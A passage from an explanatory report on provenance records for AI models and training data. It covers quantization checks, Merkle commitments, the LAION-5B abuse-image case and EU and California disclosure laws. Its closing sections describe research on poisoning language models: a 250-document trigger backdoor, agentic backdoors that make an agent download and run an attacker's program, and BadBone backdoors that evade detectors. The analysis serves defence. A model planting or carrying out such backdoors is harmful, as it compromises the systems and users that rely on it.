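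Rebuilding also can't detect a problem in the inputs. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack on GGUF that hides malicious behaviour in a full-precision model until somebody quantizes it. An honest volunteer could therefore produce a harmful file, and every rebuilder would get the same file, so the log would show a match. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and didn't get a working attack. Testing the quantized copy itself is still a sensible precaution, because good results from the original may not carry over.

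The inputs to quantization could also come from a dishonest volunteer. Developers usually release a model in another format, and the volunteer converts it to a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing. The manifest would identify that file, but a verifier still has to check that it matches the developer's release. Liu and Tsai reproduced this conversion exactly for the one model they tried. A calibration file is harder to judge because the manifest shows which one the volunteer used, but not whether the volunteer chose it to cause harm.

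The software is another shared input. Rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing, according to a paper by Muto and Suzaki that Reproducible Builds summarises. If a llama.cpp release contained a backdoor, every rebuilder who used that release would produce the same bad copy, and their results would match.

Finally, the method depends on quantization producing the same file every time. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU. Quantization methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be as repeatable. For those, a publisher might need a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran.

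### Why spot checks are not enough

A verifier could try to save work by rebuilding only a random part of the model. Suppose a model has 10,000 units and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an altered unit, so the chance of missing all of them after *k* checks is about 0.999 to the power *k*. After 3,000 checks, the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one.

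A verifier who never checks the same unit twice does slightly better. With *N* units, *m* of them altered, the exact chance of detection is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *N*. For the example, this reaches 95 per cent after about 2,590 checks, or roughly a quarter of the model.

The verifier has to check more units when the attacker changes fewer of them. About 300 checks would be enough if 100 of the 10,000 units were altered, but the verifier would have to check 9,500 if only one was. This is a serious weakness, because Liu and Tsai's attack on "the opposite of hot" changed only a tiny part of the model.

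Real models are much larger. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million units of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, about 810,000 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change. The verifier would also need to confirm that the original weights used in each check were genuine. With an ordinary hash of the whole file, the verifier would have to download the entire original, about 14 GB, and might as well rebuild the whole copy.

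### Records for fine-tunes, adapters and merges

Quantization normally starts from one model and is meant to preserve its behaviour, but other derived models are meant to behave differently, and some have several parent models. Liu and Tsai didn't test these other models, but their list of inputs suggests what a lineage record would need to contain.

| Derived model | What the record should identify | Could an outsider repeat the step? |
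|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Parent, recipe, calibration file and build environment | Often, if all the inputs are available |
| Fine-tune | Parent, training data, code, settings and the platform that ran the job | Rarely |
| Adapter | The same as for a fine-tune, including the exact model it was trained to modify | Rarely |
| Merge | Every parent, the method, the proportions and the software | Probably, if the method is simple arithmetic |

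The record should identify each parent by its digest, because a repository's owner can replace the files without changing its name. When Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion to GGUF, they had to specify a revision of the developer's repository. People can also disagree about what counts as a descendant if they rely on names and tags. Hugging Face counts 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag.

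For a fine-tune, the parent model's digest does not cover what the new training added, so the record also needs build provenance from the platform that ran the job. A user loads an adapter alongside the original model, and the two together determine the model's behaviour. Each file can have a valid signature, but neither signature covers the combination, so the application that loads them should also record both digests and check that the adapter was made for that model.

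A simple merge might take 60 per cent of each weight from one model and 40 per cent from another. If a weight is 0.20 in the first model and 0.50 in the second, the merged value is 0.32. Nobody can recover the parents' values from 0.32 alone, but anyone with both parents and the proportions can repeat the calculation. The rounding problem could appear here too, so the record should include the software and processor type.

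Fine-tuning, merging and quantization often follow one another. A volunteer may quantize a merge of two fine-tunes, each made by a different person from the same signed model. A verifier can trace the quantized copy back to that model only if every step has a record. If the person who made the merge kept no record, the verifier can confirm that the volunteer quantized the merge faithfully but can't establish which models were merged.

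## Records of where training data came from

A provenance record can identify a set of hospital scans by its digest, which a company can check before training on them. The digest does not show which hospital took the scans, whether the patients agreed to their use in training, or how somebody edited the images beforehand. Developers call all of this information "data provenance", but each part needs its own evidence.

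### Four questions about a dataset

Chaudhuri and colleagues define data provenance as a record of the source of every example used to train and evaluate a model. Their checklist for models in production also covers how developers cleaned the data and whether copyright, licences or location data call for approval before training. A buyer of data has to check all of this, as well as the integrity of the files.

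Suppose the X-ray company buys 200,000 scans from a broker.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the scans come from? | The hospital's name and the dates of collection | The hospital had no right to share them |
| What rights cover them? | A contract, a licence and the patients' consent forms | The broker delivered scans that the contract does not cover |
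| What did anyone do to them? | The cleaning script and its version | Somebody changed labels after the script ran |
| Are the files unchanged? | A signed digest | The scans were stolen or mislabelled before anyone signed |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The broker might correctly name the hospital even though the patients agreed only to academic research. The company might have a signed digest, a valid contract and an exact copy of the cleaning script, and still not know that the broker had mixed in scans from a second hospital.

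The rights to use data can change while the files stay the same. A patient may withdraw consent, or a licence may expire, and the files will still match their old digest. A record of rights therefore needs a date, and somebody has to review it before each new use.

Cleaning the scans changes the digest even if the source and the rights stay the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating the cleaned scans as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document that links to the original. The company would then have a digest for each version and a record of the steps between them.

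Google's internal catalogue covers the four questions unevenly. Its fields for each dataset include a name, a version identifier, dates, a format, a location, an owner, documentation, a description of the contents and a SHA-256 hash. The hash helps with integrity, but Chaudhuri and colleagues list no separate field for a licence or the outside source, so that information would presumably have to go into the documentation.

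### How much detail to record

In 2024, Google had not decided how detailed its records of training data should be. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe options ranging from a dataset's address to a cryptographic structure that covers every record in the dataset. The table shows four of these options.

| What the developer records | Size | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's address | A line of text | Where the developer got the data, though the address may now lead to something else |
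| The address and a version number | A line of text | Which release it was, if the publisher changes the number with every edit |
| A digest of each file | 32 bytes per file | Whether a file has changed |
| A commitment to every record | 32 bytes to publish, and 32 bytes per record to keep | Whether a particular record is in the dataset |

A file digest is enough to detect tampering, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute about one photograph. To show that the photograph is in a file of a billion images, the developer would have to hand over the whole file so that the other side could hash it. A Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses to hash model weights, avoids this.

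### A commitment to a billion records

For a dataset with four records, A, B, C and D, the developer first hashes each record. The developer then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together gives a single digest, the root, which the developer publishes before any dispute arises.

To prove later that C is in the dataset, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D and then with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final hash with the published root. The verifier never sees the other three records. If the developer substituted a different record for C, the final hash would not match the root.

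The proof grows slowly because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. For one billion records:

- The hashes of the individual records take up 1,000,000,000 × 32 bytes, or 32 GB.
- The tree has 30 levels of pairing, because 2 to the power 30 is about 1.07 billion.
- A proof for one record needs one hash per level, so it takes up 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, plus a few bytes for the record's position.

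Doubling the dataset to two billion records would add only one hash to the proof. The developer could store the upper levels in about another 32 GB, or recompute them when needed. A billion images would fill many terabytes, so the extra storage would be small by comparison.

The contents of a short record can sometimes be guessed from its hash. If a record contains only a patient's name and diagnosis, someone who receives its hash as part of another record's proof could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only in a proof about that record. However, an outsider with a copy of a photograph can then no longer look it up in a published list of hashes and has to ask the developer.

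The timing of the commitment matters because later tests on the model are a weak substitute. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research indicating that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute that a specific record was used in training. The paper proposes that developers commit in advance to a manifest of the data sources, preprocessing and licences. This manifest would address more than one of the four questions, but its source and licence entries would still be the developer's own claims.

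### Proving that a record was left out

Many people want to confirm that a developer did not use their work. An ordinary Merkle tree can hold records in any order, so the developer would have to disclose all 32 GB of hashes to show that a particular hash is absent.

Sorting the hashes makes the proof much shorter. Suppose the developer sorts a dataset containing the texts "Hello", "d", "c" and "b" by SHA-256 digest.

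| Position | Record | Start of digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hello | 185f8db3 |
| 2 | d | 18ac3e73 |
| 3 | c | 2e7d2c03 |
| 4 | b | 3e23e816 |

The digest of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, which would belong between positions 2 and 3. The developer proves that the records at those positions are in the tree, and since they are adjacent, "hello" is not in the tree. For a tree of a billion records, the two proofs together take up less than 2 kB.

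The argument works only if the hashes are sorted. A developer who put the hash of "hello" out of order at the end of the list could still show the two hashes it should fall between and claim that it was absent, so an auditor has to check the order of all the hashes at least once.

The example also shows that the proof misses near-copies. The dataset contains "Hello", which most people would regard as the same word, but its digest is unrelated. The same thing happens when somebody crops a photograph, resizes it or saves it again at lower quality. Its owner could receive a valid proof that the original file was absent from a dataset that contained ten slightly different copies.

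Perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar fingerprints, can find many of these copies. The developer has to decide how close a match must be, and any threshold will miss some copies and flag some unrelated images. The short proof also stops working, because similar images are not reliably neighbours in a sorted list. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study of a registry in which owners could use content-based fingerprints to reserve their rights. Developers could use it to filter data before training, which seems more practical than asking them to prove afterwards that every version of a work was absent.

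Incentives also make absence harder to prove than presence. Developers have little reason to fake a proof that a photograph is in the dataset, because such a proof is usually an admission. But a developer who wants to deny using the photograph can train on it and leave it out of the tree. A proof of absence is therefore convincing only with evidence that the training run used nothing outside the tree, such as complete platform records or a cryptographic proof of training.

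### Croissant and a stable digest

Most datasets have many files, so a provenance record needs a way to identify all of them together. Croissant can provide one. It is a format for machine-readable descriptions that publishers distribute with their datasets. The industry consortium MLCommons released it in 2024, and hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support it.

A Croissant description can include the dataset's name, creator, licence and version. It also lists the files, with an address and a SHA-256 hash for each, and describes how their contents are organised into records and fields. Its main purpose is to let different training tools load the same dataset without custom code, but the hashes are also useful for provenance.

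If the X-ray company hashes the description, the digest covers every file whose hash the description lists. The training platform can put that digest in its provenance statement. A later user can check the description against the digest and then check each file against the description. This works much like the manifest in a model signature, though the publisher has to preserve the exact text of the description.

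Croissant does not require a signature, so the publisher has to add one to stop an attacker from replacing a file and its hash together. The hashes also help only if publishers fill them in, and they don't suit data that grows constantly. Croissant lets a publisher mark such a dataset as live, which warns users that two downloads may differ.

### When a dataset is a list of links

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. This avoids copying billions of pictures. A hash of the list shows that the addresses are unchanged, but the website owners can replace the images at any time.

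Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit datasets published as lists of image addresses. Some of the listed domains had since expired, and anyone could buy them. A buyer could then serve new images from the old addresses, so later users would train on pictures the publisher had never reviewed. They called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different data.

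"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular image datasets, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. An attacker may not need a large share of the dataset. In later work on language models, Anthropic and its collaborators planted a backdoor with only 250 documents.

A publisher can close this gap by recording a hash of each image at the time of review. The user's software then rejects any download whose hash does not match. This check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website compresses its pictures, so users lose some good data. Nor can a hash recover an image that has disappeared from the web. A publisher can avoid both problems by storing and distributing the images itself, if it can do so legally.

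Content hashes don't protect against data that was already malicious when it was reviewed. Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets made from regular snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page edits the page just before. Moderators may reverse the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and a hash of the snapshot will match the malicious version for as long as people use it. The attack has to be stopped before the snapshot is hashed, for example by making the timing of snapshots unpredictable or by including edits only after moderators have had time to check them.

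### Tracing the abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows how a record of data helps after somebody finds a problem. The German non-profit LAION published this list of 5.85 billion links and captions in 2022, and developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B dataset that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Because possessing such images is generally illegal, he relied largely on automated classifiers and on comparisons with hashes of known material. Only about one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so manual review would have had little chance of finding them.

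LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its entries with lists of known links and image hashes from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had confirmed.

Thiel could do this work because LAION had published its list. The public could also identify some of the affected models because the developers of early Stable Diffusion versions had disclosed using LAION data. If a developer keeps its sources secret, outsiders may never know that a discovery like Thiel's applies to its model.

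Links stop working over time, so two developers who used the same list of links in different months would have downloaded different images. Nobody can tell from the list alone whether a particular developer received a particular abusive image. A developer who had kept a hash of every image could have checked by comparing those hashes with the ones held by child-protection organisations. The comparison would have missed altered copies unless the developer had also kept perceptual hashes.

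Tracing the images did not remove their influence from models already trained on them. LAION could correct its list and tell users to delete old copies, but developers would still have had to retrain or withdraw those models.

### Audits and standards for data

Tracing where data came from is easier than establishing who may use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has carried out the largest public audits of usage rights. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. They traced each one to its original creators and compared the creators' licence with the one shown on popular hosting sites.

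The sites gave no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and the licences they did give were wrong more than half the time. A company that copied these entries into a provenance statement or a bill of materials would have recorded many mistakes, and signing the document would not have corrected them.

The group's audit of almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, published in 2024, found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. For example, a researcher may release a collection of video transcripts under a permissive licence even though the video site forbids commercial reuse. Even an accurate copy of the dataset's licence won't show this conflict, so the record also has to include the terms of the original source.

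Those terms also change. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), another audit by the initiative, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, website owners had closed off at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a large web dataset, to AI crawlers. For the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28 per cent. A 2019 copy of C4 would have the same digest before and after these restrictions, so the digest can't be used to detect that website owners' wishes have changed.

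Companies that trade data have tried to solve the problem with standard forms. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large businesses that includes IBM, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. The first version has 22 fields in three groups, covering a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use. The fields include where the data originated, how it was generated, where its owner keeps the consent documents and which licence applies.

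A standard form makes missing answers obvious, lets software compare suppliers, and gives buyers something definite to rely on in a contract. But suppliers fill it in themselves, so a careless one can make the same mistakes the Data Provenance Initiative found on hosting sites. The audits suggest that buyers should trace at least a sample of the entries to their sources.

### The EU's public summary

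Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and it includes those who release their models freely. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what they must publish, using a mandatory template with three parts:

- The first part identifies the provider and the model, and describes the types and approximate amounts of data.
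- The second part lists sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.
- The third part describes relevant processing, such as how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content.

The template requires providers to name all large public datasets they used. For scraped data, they must name their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a crawler collected data from 30 million domains, a large company would list three million, which would probably not include an illustrator's little-known website.

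The European Commission recommends that providers answer questions from such owners about their own domains, but this is voluntary. EU copyright law allows text and data mining unless an owner has reserved the rights, for example in machine-readable form on a website. Collection dates may help owners who did so check whether the reservation was already in place when the crawler was active. The exact scope of the mining exception is uncertain, and a case on its interpretation is before the EU's Court of Justice.

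When a company modifies someone else's model enough to become the provider of a new one, its summary covers only the data used for the modification and refers to the original model's summary. The Commission's description of the template does not mention hashes or signatures, so a reader can trace the model's lineage only by name.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change the 2027 deadline. Providers of older models may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to recover, but they must state and justify those gaps.

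Early compliance was uneven. Hugging Face had published detailed summaries by January 2026, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and soon used it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, one about safety and another sent to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

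Accounts differ on the date of the requests and the number of companies that received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and puts the number of companies in the copyright group at more than 30. The date must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by 26 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The figure of 30 seems to be the total for both sets of requests, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data.

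A provider that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether copyright protects any of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. The law does not require developers to provide evidence that the data is unchanged.

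*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on one of her drawings. The summary that California's AB 2013 requires might give her a source and a collection period to investigate. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may still not find out whether xAI used her drawing.

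xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block the law. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend enforcement while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. As the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

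xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of its arguments and pointed to recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force.

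### Declarations and attestations

Both laws require summaries from the developer, but neither requires a signature or a digest, so the summaries are declarations rather than attestations. A reader cannot confirm that a summary describes the exact model in use, or that the developer has not edited the web page since publishing it.

Developers could fix those two weaknesses by signing each summary together with the digests of the model and its datasets, but a signed summary could still be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, from a period of 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me" (Atkins, 2026, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). A signature would not have resolved the judge's doubt, because it would have shown only that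 the list came from Meta.

In both cases the main safeguard is legal. The European Commission says the AI Office will assess whether summaries conform to the template, which is much easier than comparing them with the data. But the AI Office can also demand documents, and Mondaq notes that a provider can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to be accurate even when outsiders cannot check the summary. This threat works best if someone, such as a former employee or a party to a lawsuit, could realistically expose a false summary.

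### The trade-secret objection

xAI argues that the choice of training datasets and the way a developer uses them are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The concern is that a competitor could learn which sources were worth collecting without paying for the experiments that identified them. xAI also claims that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

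Supporters of the law reply that much of the data was never xAI's own. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group CAIDP, says that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies already working to comply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief to the Ninth Circuit, which argues that large developers control information the public needs to make informed decisions about these systems.

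The point about ownership does not fully answer xAI, because a selection of public material can be valuable even if every item in it is available elsewhere. The stronger reply is that the laws require only a high-level summary, which need not reveal how much weight a developer gave each source or which filters worked best. The EU's lawmakers accepted the same compromise in *Recital 107* of the EU AI Act, which calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, and that takes trade secrets into account.

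The compromise protects developers by leaving out the details that an illustrator or a photographer would most like to see. A Merkle commitment could reduce that conflict. The developer would publish only the 32-byte root, which reveals nothing useful to a competitor. If a court later ordered the developer to disclose its records, an expert could compare them with the root and confirm that nobody had altered the list since the root was published. The list might still have been incomplete from the start, but the developer could no longer remove an embarrassing entry after a complaint without detection.

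## Poisoned data and backdoors behind a valid record

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on a billion web pages. It keeps a digest of every page, and an isolated platform signs a complete record of the run. An attacker wrote 250 of the pages to plant a backdoor that a chosen phrase triggers. The record lists all 250 pages correctly. Every signature is valid and every digest matches, but the model still has the backdoor.

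The record is accurate in this case. The attacker put the poisoned pages on the web before the laboratory's crawler collected them, and they have not changed since. An auditor could check the whole record and confirm that the laboratory trained on the pages it named, but the record identifies only the sources and does not include an assessment of their content.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

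The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, that would mean roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

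They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with an extract of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it without further training.

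The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, or unpredictability. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

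Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and fine-tuned another to answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A company therefore can't rely on diluting a few bad examples with many good ones.

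The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data did gradually weaken the language-switching backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 is best read as a rough guide for simple backdoors.

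### More harmful behaviour

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could run a command that downloaded and started the attacker's program.

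A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued it on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, and on 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks against 58.3 per cent for a clean one, so an ordinary evaluation would not have detected the poisoning.

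But 0.1 per cent of this training set was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. Although 2,500 is ten times the number in the 2025 study, the effect was much weaker, so that study does not show that 250 documents can take over an agent.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for models trained to prefer one brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The results may differ because this bias needed no trigger. Post-training on ordinary conversations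 might weaken a general preference but not a behaviour that those conversations never activate. Neither team tested models near the size of today's leading ones.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

The laboratory could have people read a random sample of its data. If they read 100,000 of the billion documents, each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 250 is

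1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 per cent. Larger samples do better, at a price.

| Documents read | Chance of including a poisoned one | Working time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 per cent | 1,700 hours |
| 1 million | 22 per cent | 17,000 hours |
| 12 million | 95 per cent | 200,000 hours |

The review in the last row would take 100 people about a year, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned document when they saw it. A page that turns into gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical notes.

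A program can screen the whole collection, and it can help even if it misses some poisoned documents. A filter that removed 90 per cent of them would leave 25 of the 250, well below the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents so that 250 remained. Filtering therefore makes the attack harder, but the laboratory can't be sure of stopping it.

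### BadBone

Outsiders can poison web pages, but a backdoor can also come from a model's supplier. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The attacker publishes a backbone model, a general pretrained model that other people adapt to their own tasks. The victim adapts it by visual prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels that, when added to every image, steers the model towards the new task.

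The attacker simulates this adaptation in advance and adjusts the model's weights so that the backdoor works only when both a trained border and a trigger, here a small white square, are present. In one test, before any adaptation, the model gave images with the square the attacker's chosen label 0.10 per cent of the time, the same rate as a clean model.

The attack rarely failed after adaptation. When Yang and colleagues adapted the ResNet50 model to recognise everyday objects, 98.66 per cent of images with the square received the attacker's label, compared with 12.44 per cent for a clean model. The attack's success rate was 99.19 per cent for house numbers and 96.92 per cent for satellite pictures.

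The poisoned ResNet50 also looked better than an ordinary one. After adaptation, it scored 91.04 per cent on clean pictures of everyday objects, compared with 51.58 per cent for the ordinary model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A careful user might notice that the poisoned model's accuracy on its original task had fallen from 76.15 to 72.03 per cent.

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences, the first four in the table on six poisoned models and the last two on one.

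| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Judged all six models clean |
| ABS | Detection | Judged all six models clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Strongly flagged the two BiT models, but mostly missed the four ResNet models |
| NAD | Removal | Left the attack largely effective |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.52 to 52.10 per cent |
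| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.94 per cent |

Yang and colleagues seem harsh in counting CLP as a failure because it reduced accuracy. A clean model of the same type scored 54.10 per cent after adaptation, so CLP mostly removed the advantage the attacker had added.

Yang and colleagues attribute the missed detections to the backdoor's dormancy. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* similarly describes a user who scans the model, gets a clean result and only then adapts it. But dormancy before adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models they had already adapted, when only the trigger was missing. Scanning again after adaptation may therefore not help.

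To work well, the attack requires the attacker to know roughly what the victim will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the victim's task was to recognise objects, the trigger still worked 79.26 per cent of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell to 11.50 per cent. That is little better than guessing among the ten possible answers, so the victim would probably reject the model. The victim must also use prompt learning and follow the supplier's advice on matching the model's old labels to the new ones. Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the results do not show that a language model could hide a backdoor this way.

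Because the attacker is the supplier, the signature on the poisoned model would be genuine. The training record could even list the doctored images, with the correct digest and an uninformative name.

### Does provenance give false comfort?

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the 2025 study. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley compares AI to a plumbing system whose owners have polished the taps and neglected leaking pipes. On this view, provenance is how to look after the pipes.

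The objection is that a provenance record would not have revealed the poisoned documents. All 250 would have appeared in it as part of the same web crawl as the rest of the data. A company that sees a verified record may also skip tests it would have run on an unsigned model. Provenance would then help the attacker, because the poisoned model would look more trustworthy than a harmless one without a record.

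The risk from a valid record on a poisoned model depends on how the buyer uses the record. A company that treats a signature only as evidence of origin, and still tests the model, loses nothing by checking the signature. Supporters of provenance also claim three benefits even when the record can't reveal the poison: it narrows down who could have planted the data, helps find every affected model once someone discovers a bad source, and lets buyers refuse unknown sources. All three benefits depend heavily on the kind of data and are weakest for data from the open web.

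### Who could have planted it?

Suppose the X-ray company finds mislabelled scans in hospital B's dataset. If its records show who labelled each scan and who edited the files, investigators may have only a few people to question. The same applies to fine-tuning data from named contractors. Such records may also discourage employees from tampering with data if they know their changes are recorded under their names. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* calls record-keeping a "strong deterrent", though it cites no evidence.

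On the open web, the list of suspects can include anyone able to post a comment. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set:

- Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section.
- When the software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived.
- Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for language and quality.

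Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final set would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

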